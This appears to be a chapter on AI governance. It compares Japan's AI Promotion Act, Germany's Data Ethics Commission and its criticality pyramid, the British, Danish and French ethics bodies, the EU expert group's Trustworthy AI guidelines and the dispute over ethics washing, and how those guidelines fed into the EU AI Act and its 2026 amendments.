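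Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Companies that develop or use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice, but it cannot fine companies or ban products under the Act. The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet under the prime minister. In December 2025 the headquarters issued a nonbinding guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI. That month the cabinet of Prime Minister Takaichi, who had taken the eight principles to Takamatsu in 2016, approved a national AI plan.

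Supporters of this design can argue that it fits the rest of Japanese policy. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, describes a strategy of promoting innovation, adjusting soft law as technology changes, and keeping Japan's rules compatible with other countries'. A government that doesn't yet know what to require may also learn more from companies that aren't afraid of a fine. Japan's privacy, copyright and criminal laws still apply to those companies and carry their own penalties.

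The Act relies on voluntary cooperation, which works best with companies that would have behaved well anyway. Suppose a lender's system wrongly rejects thousands of applicants and the lender gives officials only vague answers. The Act requires the lender to cooperate, but officials can compel it only if it has broken another law. A large Japanese bank would probably give in because it needs its regulators' goodwill, but a small firm or a foreign developer with little business in Japan has less to lose. Even if the lender cooperates fully, the Act gives the rejected applicants no right to a new decision.

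So there is a fairly good case for the Act as a way to gather information, but a poor one for it as a way to protect individuals. The study group left room for stronger rules by recommending that the government keep reviewing the legal system as risks develop. The governing party has shown little interest in stronger rules. The governance chapter of the Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in April 2026, proposes moving the debate from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust". The same paper describes AI that plans and carries out whole tasks without step-by-step instructions. Such AI leaves officials less time to ask for cooperation before harm is done.

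## 2016–2026: national ethics commissions in Germany, the United Kingdom, Denmark and France

Japan's council expected companies to turn its principles into detailed rules. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which reported in the same year, wanted legislators to write the rules, and it proposed a scale for deciding how strictly the law should treat each algorithmic system. The German commission was temporary, while Britain, Denmark and France set up bodies that they intended to keep, although the British one lost its independent board after about five years.

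### Rules for driverless cars

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a temporary commission, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, how automated cars should behave. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving heard from engineers, ethicists and the managing director of the German car industry's association, and published twenty rules in June 2017.

Under the best-known rule, a car's software may not use age, sex, or physical or mental condition to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. For example, if the car must hit either a child or an old man, the software may not pick the man because he is old. The commission accepted, however, that manufacturers might program cars to injure as few people as possible overall.

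Germany's parliament wrote the 2017 ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its 2021 law on driverless vehicles. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, an article about that law, links such vehicles to AI because both reduce human involvement and depend on data. But the ban was unusually easy to legislate because it specified what manufacturers' software must not do and applied to one kind of machine that already needed official approval.

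### The Data Ethics Commission

The German federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission on 18 July 2018 and wanted its advice within a year. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst and the medical ethicist Christiane Woopen chaired the sixteen-member commission. According to *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), a press release from the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), the members came from research, politics, industry, and privacy and consumer organisations. The commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, was one of them.

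Marit Hansen, another member, described the Commission's work in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a German magazine on computing and society. The Commission met every month for at least two days. Hansen wrote that people from different disciplines can mean quite different things by the same term, and that a group needs time at the start to sort this out. Finding that time was difficult because the government expected an opinion after a year.

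The German government sent the Data Ethics Commission questions about automated forecasts and decisions, AI, and data. The Commission rearranged these topics, and in the summary of its opinion, the Data Ethics Commission (2019) treated AI as one kind of algorithmic system, which raises many of the same ethical and legal questions as the others. Its 75 recommendations therefore cover a housing office that ranks applicants with a spreadsheet, whereas Japan's principles probably don't.

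The Commission named seven principles: human dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. It did not think these principles could replace regulation, especially where fundamental rights are at stake and an elected legislature should decide. It also warned that very rigid laws could leave German companies unable to keep up with technology elsewhere.

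### Data, algorithms and who really decides

The Commission divided its subject into a data perspective and an algorithms perspective. The data perspective deals with where data come from and what rights people should have regarding data they helped to produce. Suppose a farmer's harvester measures the moisture of each field and sends the readings to the manufacturer. The Commission did not want the farmer to own the readings, because it thought exclusive ownership of data would create new problems without solving any existing ones.

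Instead, it proposed weighing five factors: how much the farmer contributed, how strong her interest is, what conflicting interests the manufacturer or others have, what the public interest is, and which side has more power. Depending on the result, she might be able to stop a use of the readings, demand their correction or get access to them. She could claim a share of the profits only under very narrow conditions.

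The Commission went further than the American research rules on personal data. It proposed a criminal ban on re-identifying people in anonymous data, and a ban on undoing pseudonyms except for a few narrowly defined reasons. An analyst who worked out from fare-card records and public minutes that Maria attends a clinic would normally violate the ban on undoing pseudonyms, even though both datasets were public.

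The algorithms perspective deals with how a system affects people, even if the data it uses has no connection with them. For example, a city could plan its bus routes with a system that processes only traffic counts. If the system leaves a poor district without buses, it harms the residents, but data protection law would not help them because the system processed no data about them.

The Commission also distinguished three kinds of decision, according to how much the algorithm leaves to a person. A benefits office could make any of them:

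- **Algorithm-based:** an official decides with the help of information from an algorithm, for example by reading a risk score alongside the claimant's file.
- **Algorithm-driven:** an official still decides, but the algorithm's output restricts any real choice. She might have two minutes for each claim and have to justify every departure from the score.
- **Algorithm-determined:** the consequence follows automatically. The system refuses the claim and sends the letter.

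Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is aimed at algorithm-determined decisions, which are made without human involvement. *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission*, a paper by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), notes that people often adopt a decision prepared by a system without examining it further. An organisation could therefore avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

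The Commission wanted safeguards to cover algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions too. In exchange, it would have replaced Article 22's prohibition with more flexible, risk-based rules. More people would have had some protection, but a legislature could have used that flexibility to permit fully automated decisions that the GDPR forbids.

### The criticality pyramid

The Commission's most influential idea was a pyramid with five levels of "criticality", meaning potential for harm. A system's level depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Severity covers the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on the algorithm's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. The level may also depend on whether the state or a company runs the system, and on the company's market power.

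| Level | Potential for harm | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Only the quality rules that apply to any product | The algorithm in a drinks machine |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, information for affected people, official checks after launch | Online prices that follow supply and demand but are not personalised |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Level 2 measures, and possibly official approval before use | A city's system for assessing housing benefit claims |
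| 4 | Serious | Stricter oversight, which may include publishing the factors, their weights and the decision model, and giving regulators a live connection to the system | A credit score that nearly every lender in the country uses |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban | Certain autonomous weapons |

The examples for levels 3 and 4 are illustrations. Those for levels 1 and 2 come from the full opinion, as quoted in *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), the response from Bitkom, the digital industry's association. The weapons example appears in vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021), a review of how far governments had followed the advice. In the level 2 example, the Commission was concerned about hidden discrimination. If a shop's prices rise every evening with demand, people who work during the day will pay more.

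The Commission based the pyramid on a model by Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, explain that the model's two dimensions are the damage a system could do to individuals and society, and the chance of repairing that damage or getting a fresh assessment after a mistake. A bad film recommendation does little harm, and the user can try another service. A wrong credit score can keep someone from getting a home, and going to another bank won't help if every bank buys its scores from the same agency.

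Heesen and colleagues add that the same system can be unproblematic in one setting and highly critical in another, so regulators need to assess each use separately. They think criticality is a promising concept, but warn that it simplifies a great deal and that people often cannot foresee the harm from AI.

The pyramid would have helped the woman whom a benefits system confused with a debtor. From level 2 upwards, the office would have to tell her that it used an algorithmic system and publish a risk assessment covering matters such as bias and error rates. In some cases it would also have to explain the decision in her case. The Commission thus specified a duty and who must carry it out, which the transparency clause in Japan's *Social Principles* did not. The Commission also wanted affected people to be able to challenge decisions and act against mistakes, but left legislators to work out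 how.

### Industry's objections

Bitkom thought the scale started much too low. It asked whether the state must supervise everything more dangerous than a drinks machine, the Commission's example of a system that needs no special rules. The dispute seems partly to be about a badly chosen example. Bitkom acknowledged that the Commission meant the harmless area to be large, and Wendehorst, in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, confirms that most algorithmic systems were supposed to need no regulation.

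Bitkom had a stronger case when it complained that nobody could tell the levels apart. A company cannot work out from the words "some", "significant" and "serious" whether it needs official approval. The Commission left the pyramid unfinished and asked legislators to write more exact criteria. Bitkom appears to have misread the scheme when it complained that it seemed to ignore the probability of harm, since likelihood is one of the two elements of criticality.

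Bitkom doubted that people gain anything from knowing that a machine handled their request if the machine granted it. As an alternative to labelling, it suggested considering a right to a manual check of unfavourable automated decisions. A refused claimant would gain more from a manual check than from a label, but she would first need to know that an automated system was involved, so the two proposals work better together.

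The Commission also wanted companies that run free online services to offer reasonable alternatives, such as a paid version, to people who don't want to release their data for commercial use. Bitkom called compulsory paid versions a disproportionate interference with business and added that some people might be unable to afford them. Such objections make it hard to accept vzbv's view that the Commission's balanced membership gave its advice a broad social consensus. vzbv was also partly praising its own work, since it had a seat on the Commission.

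### What the German government adopted

The Commission had asked for most of its scheme to become an EU regulation, with more detailed rules for each sector. The German government took up part of this. Heesen and colleagues report that in 2020 it told the European Commission it favoured risk-based regulation with more than two levels, and asked for a review of gaps in the GDPR on profiling and scoring. The EU's later AI Act sorts systems into risk categories that resemble the pyramid's.

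Progress within Germany was slower. In October 2021 vzbv compared ten of the recommendations with what the German government and the European Commission had done:

- **Data intermediaries:** the Commission wanted rules for services that manage people's data on their behalf. Parliament had passed a law recognising services that manage consent, which vzbv broadly supported.
- **Anonymous data:** the government planned to support research and standards on anonymisation, but its data strategy did not mention a ban on re-identification.
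- **Explanations and risk assessments:** vzbv found no clear commitment to make operators explain individual decisions, and no effort by the government to secure a European duty to publish risk assessments.
- **A national centre of expertise:** the Commission wanted a centre to help regulators examine algorithmic systems. The government had created an observatory for AI in work and society, but direct support for regulators was not among its stated tasks.

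The federation concluded that both governments' plans fell well short of the advice, and suspected strong pressure from business.

Wendehorst (2024), the Commission's co-chair, was much more positive in *Datenethikkommission revisited*. She found that lawmakers had addressed the overwhelming majority of the recommendations in one form or another, mostly at EU level. The two reviews differ partly because the EU adopted several digital laws between them. But Wendehorst was judging her own commission's work, and "addressed" is a lenient test, since a law can count even where it departs from the advice. The EU's Data Governance Act, for example, set up a different model of data trustee from the one the Commission had proposed.

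Wendehorst also listed unsolved problems. One was personalised insurance, where the Commission had wanted to cap the price difference between customers whose insurer monitors their behaviour and those whose insurer does not. Others were what happens to a person's data after death, how to make manufacturers design products that protect privacy, and how the law should attribute the actions of AI. In Germany itself, Wendehorst saw progress almost only where interest groups had pressed hard for it.

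In Wendehorst's view, by 2024 lawmakers had either dealt with nearly all of the recommendations or made their wording obsolete. The Commission could not revise its advice because its mandate had ended with the opinion. Wendehorst thought an update would be a largely new assignment and would need some new members, particularly social scientists.

### The German Ethics Council returns to AI

The German Ethics Council, a standing body, returned to the subject in *Humans and Machines* (2023), an opinion on AI requested by the president of the Bundestag. It appeared on 20 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. At the launch, Buyx (2023), who chaired the Council, pointed out that machine learning had been in use for much longer, in tasks such as diagnosing cancer and helping pupils learn English vocabulary.

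The Council examined whether handing tasks to AI in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration expands or reduces human authorship, meaning people's ability to act for their own reasons and take responsibility for the result. Software that points out a faint shadow on a scan may expand a radiologist's authorship, but her authorship shrinks if the hospital then halves the time for each scan so that she can only accept what the software suggests.

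This is close to the Data Ethics Commission's idea of an algorithm-driven decision. But the German Ethics Council asked about the work itself as well as the danger of a wrong result. The radiologist may lose authorship even if the software is always right, and a scale based on potential harm could easily miss that.

### Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The British government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, inside the ministry then responsible for digital policy. Ministers had said they would establish it in law, but they never did. Its independence depended mainly on its advisory board, which a minister appointed.

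The Centre's November 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decision-making produced the advice that is easiest to trace. It recommended a mandatory duty of transparency for public bodies whose algorithms have a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. A year later the government published a standard form for public bodies to describe such systems, and in February 2024 it announced that central departments would have to use it.

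The resulting duty is narrower than the one in the German pyramid. A department has to publish a record of its system, but it doesn't have to write to the person whose claim the system assessed. The requirement is also government policy rather than legislation, so ministers can change it without Parliament's approval.

The government had let the advisory board end in September 2023, before that announcement. In February 2024 it renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Centre's place inside a ministry turned out to be a greater threat to its independence than the links to industry that had worried critics. Civil servants can give good advice on ethics, but they cannot easily criticise their own minister in public.

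### Denmark and France

Denmark began with a temporary expert group in 2018. The government created a standing Data Ethics Council in 2019 on the group's advice. The Council chooses its own subjects and publishes its opinions, but it exists by government decision rather than under its own statute.

The Danish expert group's proposal that large companies report on their data ethics had the clearest result of any Danish advice. Parliament made it law in 2020, and since 2021 these companies have had to describe their data ethics policy in their annual reports or explain why they have none. The law sets no standard for the quality of the policy, but journalists and investors can compare what a company promised with what it did, which makes the requirement firmer than most soft law.

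France's digital ethics committee grew out of its national bioethics committee. In 2019 the prime minister asked the bioethics committee to start a pilot committee for digital ethics, which began work that December under the computer scientist Claude Kirchner. The pilot had no legal basis of its own and relied on the bioethics committee's standing. It gave opinions on subjects including chatbots, driverless vehicles and generative AI. In May 2024 the government made it permanent by decree, as the National Consultative Committee on Digital Ethics.

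In France, too, the clearest result came from an older body, the bioethics committee. In 2018 it called for a "human guarantee" in digital medicine, so that people would continue to supervise what algorithms do. The 2021 bioethics law adopted part of this idea by requiring doctors who use a machine-learning system for diagnosis or treatment to tell the patient about it and about the interpretation it produced. Unlike the British form, the French duty informs the person concerned directly.

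### Temporary and standing bodies compared

Temporary commissions have a better record than standing councils of getting specific advice into law. The German rule on unavoidable crashes and the Danish reporting duty both became law within about four years of the advice. But governments tend to appoint temporary commissions when they already expect to legislate, which explains some of their success. Standing councils often advise on subjects on which no minister is preparing a bill.

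Capron objected to temporary commissions because nobody remains to press for action once they close. In Germany, vzbv partly filled this gap by publishing reviews one and two years after the opinion, which it could do because it had its own staff and a strong interest in the result. But an outside organisation will naturally choose the recommendations that matter to its members, and vzbv examined only ten of the 75.

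A standing body avoids this problem only if it survives, and its legal basis affects how easily a government can abolish it. The German Ethics Council has its own statute, so abolishing it would take an act of parliament. The French government set up its digital committee by decree and could repeal that decree by issuing another. British ministers needed neither a law nor a decree to end the Centre's board.

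## 2018–2026: the European Union's expert group and the AI Act

The German commission had wanted most of its scheme to become an EU regulation. In 2024 the EU passed such a regulation, the AI Act, which also drew on the EU's own ethics council, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed this temporary body in 2018. The group's ethics guidelines were voluntary, and one member accused industry of using them to delay regulation. Six of the guidelines' seven requirements nevertheless became legal duties, at least in part, for the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

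### Two earlier groups

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data, appointed a six-person Ethics Advisory Group in 2016. Its members included the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who later joined the High-Level Expert Group. The group's January 2018 report, *Towards a digital ethics*, argued that people cannot be separated from their personal data, and that trade in data can shift value from the person to the data. These were directions for further thought and offered little guidance on practical tasks such as handling a benefits claim.

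The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing council that advises the Commission, published a statement on AI and robotics on 9 March 2018. The group set out nine principles, from human dignity to sustainability, and called for an internationally recognised ethical and legal framework. It also warned that if particular regions, disciplines or industries dominated the debate, other interests in society might have no say. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher on the High-Level Expert Group, quoted that warning in slides for the European Parliament.

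### How the Commission chose 52 experts

Applications for the new group opened on the day the statement appeared. The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* allowed up to 30 members. Some would be independent individuals, some would represent an interest shared by several organisations, and the rest would be organisations such as companies, universities and trade unions. Only the independent individuals had to declare their interests. Members received expenses but no pay, and the Commission did not commit to acting on anything they wrote.

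Nearly 500 people and organisations applied to join the European Commission's expert group on AI. The Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) announced 52 members, far more than planned. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* reported that the group had 30 men and 22 women, and that Google, IBM, BMW and Bayer were among the companies represented. The chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

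Counts of members by sector vary because some members left and others replaced them, and because trade associations can count as industry or not. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted only four experts in ethics and 23 members from companies, or 26 with the lobbying associations, exactly half the group. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives 26 business representatives out of 56 members, a total that probably includes replacements. Breton's reply to the European Parliament, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Industry held between 44 and 50 per cent of the seats, depending on the count.

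Breton, then the commissioner responsible, argued that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors because the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics. That is a fair reason to appoint a good number of companies, but it doesn't explain why civil society got only six seats. EUobserver reports that internal documents show the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only after one of its own member unions gave one up.

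These counts do not show how many of the academics had industry funding, but EUobserver found at least nine academic and civil society members whose institutions had financial ties to large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory, and Andrea Renda, another member, held a chair that Google paid for. Floridi and Renda denied that the funding had influenced their work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that funding can have an effect without changing anyone's opinion, because academics who dislike the companies are less likely to apply for the posts. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check what it had known about these ties.

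### From four principles to seven requirements

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December, with five principles and ten requirements. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final version of 8 April 2019, the group dropped the principle that AI should do good and merged some of the requirements, such as robustness and safety.

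The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, but wrote only about ethics and robustness. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* explains that robustness needs separate attention because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. The group derived four principles from the fundamental rights in EU law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. It then set out what each principle would require of people who build or use AI.

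| Requirement | Principle behind it | Some of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human autonomy | People can make informed choices about a system, and someone can step in |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | Accurate results, resistance to attack, a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Good-quality data, and limits on who may see it |
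| Transparency | Explicability | Records, explanations, and notice that AI is in use |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | No unfair bias, access for disabled people, consultation with those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Attention to energy use, jobs and democracy |
| Accountability | Fairness | Audits, reports of harm, and redress |

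These derivations are matters of judgement, and the group could just as well have derived privacy from autonomy. The principles can also conflict, as when predictive policing prevents some crimes by watching people who have done nothing wrong. The group asked organisations to weigh such conflicts and document their reasoning, but said that some rights, such as dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off.

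### Following transparency down to the checklist

Under the principle of explicability, organisations should be open about an AI system's purpose and, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people affected. The transparency requirement splits this into traceability (keeping records of the data and methods behind a decision), explainability, and communication (telling people they are dealing with AI and what it can and cannot do). Klöver and Fanta note that the group was unusually specific about explainability. The group said people should be able to demand an explanation whenever AI has a decisive effect on their lives, and admitted that a more explainable system may be less accurate. Sabine Köszegi, a member from the Technical University of Vienna, said the work had mainly shown that explainability needs more research.

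In its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, the group turns each part into questions that organisations answer for themselves. For traceability, they ask whether they can find out which data led to a particular decision. For explainability, they ask whether they have explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they survey users to check that they understand. For communication, one question is whether people who use a chatbot know that it is a machine.

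The traceability question should help the woman whom a benefits system confused with a debtor, because an office that can answer yes will be able to find the stranger's credit record in her file. The explainability question may not help her. The "user" of a benefits system is normally the official who reads its output, and the list's glossary classes a recipient of benefits as a "subject". An office could explain every score to its staff, survey them once a year, truthfully answer yes to both questions and still send the woman a letter with no reasons in it. The group's principle was about the people affected, but the checklist largely omitted the duty to explain decisions to them.

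More than 350 organisations tried an early version of the list in the second half of 2019. In its White Paper on AI of February 2020, the Commission concluded from their comments that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The pilot was a weak test of the list, because the organisations were volunteers who reported on whether the questions made sense to them, and nobody measured whether the people affected by their systems were any better off.

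The group published the revised list on 17 July 2020 and finished its work six days later with a paper on healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. According to DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the technology industry's association in Brussels, the group concluded that Europeans were already well protected and that the main obstacles to AI were a lack of skills, data and infrastructure. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the gaps the Commission had just found in the law.

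### Metzinger's charge of ethics washing

On the day the Guidelines came out, Metzinger called them the best in the world on the subject and also "a compromise of which I am not proud". In his article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he accused industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies cultivate a debate about ethics to postpone or prevent laws.

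His main evidence was what happened to the "red lines". The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI that hides the fact that it is AI. Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä then instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Neither "non-negotiable" nor "red lines" appears in the final text.

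The December draft already presented the same uses as "critical concerns", so the public could never comment on a version with prohibitions. According to the WIRED article in UNDEF's *Como las Empresas de Tecnología están configurando las reglas*, Microsoft used the consultation to praise the group for choosing "concerns" over "red lines". Microsoft had no seat in the group, but it belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, whose director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, was a member.

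Others involved support much of this account. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term disappeared. Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat on the expert group, said it had pushed for red lines and objected to industry's dominance. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group rejected, so he is not a neutral witness.

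Bonefeld-Dahl replied that the group's work had been balanced, and that Europe had to avoid misuse without stopping innovation. She would not comment to Klöver and Fanta on the red lines. The Commission defended the mix of members and their range of expertise. Neither reply addressed the alleged ultimatum. Google's representative and Bonefeld-Dahl did not respond when EUobserver asked for comment.

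The group's rules would have made such a threat effective. It was supposed to decide by consensus, which gives leverage to anyone willing to walk out. If consensus failed, a proposal could pass by a simple majority of all members, or 27 out of 52. Even if all 26 members from outside business had wanted the red lines, they would have been one vote short. But outvoted members had the right to attach their reasons to the document, so a vote might still have put the prohibitions on record.

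Some of the facts fit the charge less well. Bergmann, who helped to draft the red lines, was from industry. The group also deleted a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes independent of human control, and in that dispute the threats to withdraw came from two academics, Floridi and Virginia Dignum. A footnote survived, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Metzinger's claim that the text no longer contained any non-negotiable principles was also slightly too strong, since it includes an absolute right to dignity. But that right doesn't settle whether police may scan the faces of a crowd, as a red line would have.

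Metzinger also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which he called conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy. A dishonest company with robust, reliable AI will be dishonest more effectively. The accountability requirement partly answers this objection because it is addressed to organisations, but the Guidelines gave no one the power to enforce it. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supported the Guidelines' aims but insisted that they could only be a first step.

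The group's work did not prevent legislation, if that was its purpose. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of laws to finish the Guidelines on time, which suited companies that wanted no new rules. But its second document, the policy and investment recommendations of June 2019, called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. Pachl, who shared the drafting with Bonefeld-Dahl, still thought the part on regulation "rather watered-down". The next month Ursula von der Leyen, campaigning to become president of the Commission, promised AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. The Commission produced the White Paper instead, and Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. There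 is good evidence that industry members got the prohibitions taken out, but much weaker evidence that the Guidelines delayed the law, and the delay may have been only months.

### What entered the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act as Regulation 2024/1689 in June 2024. It is directly binding in every member state, unlike the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which countries must choose to join. Most of the Act's duties fall on "providers", who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and "deployers", who use them in their work.

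| Requirement of 2019 | Binding articles | What stayed voluntary or outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (people must be able to understand, override and stop the system), 26 (deployers assign competent staff) | Oversight of systems that are not high-risk |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | The same duties for other systems |
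| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality of training and test data) | Privacy itself, which stays under the GDPR |
| Transparency | 12 (logs), 13 (instructions for deployers), 26 (notice to people affected), 50 (chatbots and deepfakes), 86 (explanation of decisions) | Explanations of most other decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias), 16 (accessibility), 27 (impact assessment by public bodies and some companies) | Diverse design teams, consultation with those affected |
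| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost none; 53 makes providers of general-purpose models document energy use | Nearly everything, under the voluntary codes in Article 95 |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management), 43 (conformity checks), 85 (complaints), 99 (fines) | Independent audits of most systems |

With a few exceptions, such as Article 50, the binding articles in the table apply only to high-risk systems. EUobserver counted five of the seven requirements in the 2021 proposal and quoted a Commission footnote that called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act". The Guidelines treat those two as a single requirement, so the other missing one is presumably accountability, which has no article of its own but is part of the Act's duties, checks and penalties. The Commission had a point about vagueness, because a court can decide whether an office kept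 logs but would struggle to decide whether a chatbot had been good for democracy. The objection is weaker for energy use, which engineers can measure.

The Act gives the woman at the benefits office considerably more protection than the checklist did. It classifies systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, so the office must tell her that it is using one, even if the system only assists an official. She can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules close much of the gap that the German commission thought Article 22 of the GDPR had left. She can also complain to a regulator, but the Act does not entitle her to a new decision. To seek one, she has to rely on her country's ordinary rules for appeals.

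Some of the red lines also returned in the Act, which bans, with qualifications, two of the four uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's list. Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. It also bans police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric features, except to find certain victims and suspects or to prevent imminent threats such as a terrorist attack. The third use, hidden AI, is covered mostly by Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not cover the fourth, autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses.

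### The Act's categories and the German pyramid

The Act sorts AI systems into four groups. It prohibits a few uses, regulates high-risk systems heavily, requires disclosure for some others such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, with stricter duties for the most powerful. Legislators added these rules during the negotiations, and neither the expert group nor the German commission had planned for anything like them.

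The Act's risk tiers clearly resemble the top and bottom of the German pyramid, which has five levels from negligible to untenable harm, but the two schemes differ more in the middle. The German commission wanted to treat significant and serious potential harm separately, so that a credit score used by nearly every lender could face closer supervision than a single city's benefits system. Under the Act, both are high-risk and subject to much the same duties. The commission would also have covered every algorithmic system, while the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the housing office with the points-based spreadsheet would have obligations only under the German scheme.

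The Act also classifies systems differently, relying mostly on lists where the German commission would have weighed the likelihood and severity of harm. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose appears in an annex covering eight areas, among them education, employment, policing and essential services. This largely addresses Bitkom's complaint that the German levels were vague. The drawback is that a harmful use missing from the annex is not classed as high-risk until someone amends the list. Legislators left some room for judgement by letting a provider declare that a system listed in the annex poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

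There is direct evidence that the expert group influenced the Act. The preamble lists all seven of the group's requirements and credits the group with them, the European Commission's 2021 proposal drew on its work, and the Commission says on its website that the requirements guided the legislation. The articles on oversight, robustness, data and transparency also follow the group's headings closely. The evidence that the risk pyramid came from a council is indirect, based on timing and resemblance. The White Paper of February 2020 had only two levels, high-risk and everything else. The German government objected later that year and asked for more, and the 2021 proposal had four. Germany's request probably helped, but the idea of regulating riskier systems more strictly is general enough that it could have come from several sources. The Commission was also reading more than a thousand other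 responses to the White Paper, and the expert group had itself recommended rules in proportion to risk.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed new dates.

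| Rules | Original date | Date under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure for chatbots | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the annex | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The negotiators also agreed to prohibit AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. The list of prohibitions has therefore grown since 2024, while the duties that put most of the expert group's requirements into practice will now take effect later. The woman at the benefits office could wait even longer, because the Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems that were already in use before the rules began into compliance.

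Companies had a reasonable case for the postponement, because a provider that has to prove its system is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy may spend a lot of money on the wrong tests. But the standards were late partly because committees found it difficult to turn general requirements into measurements, a task the Guidelines had left unfinished in 2019. Meanwhile, authorities can already impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses.

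### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

The Act also created two standing bodies, whose rules differ from the expert group's in ways relevant to Metzinger's complaint. The advisory forum gives the Commission and national governments the views of companies, civil society and academics. Article 67 requires its membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and to balance small and large firms within the commercial group. The expert group's call had asked for "balanced representation" only in general terms. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and the three European standards organisations have permanent seats on the forum.

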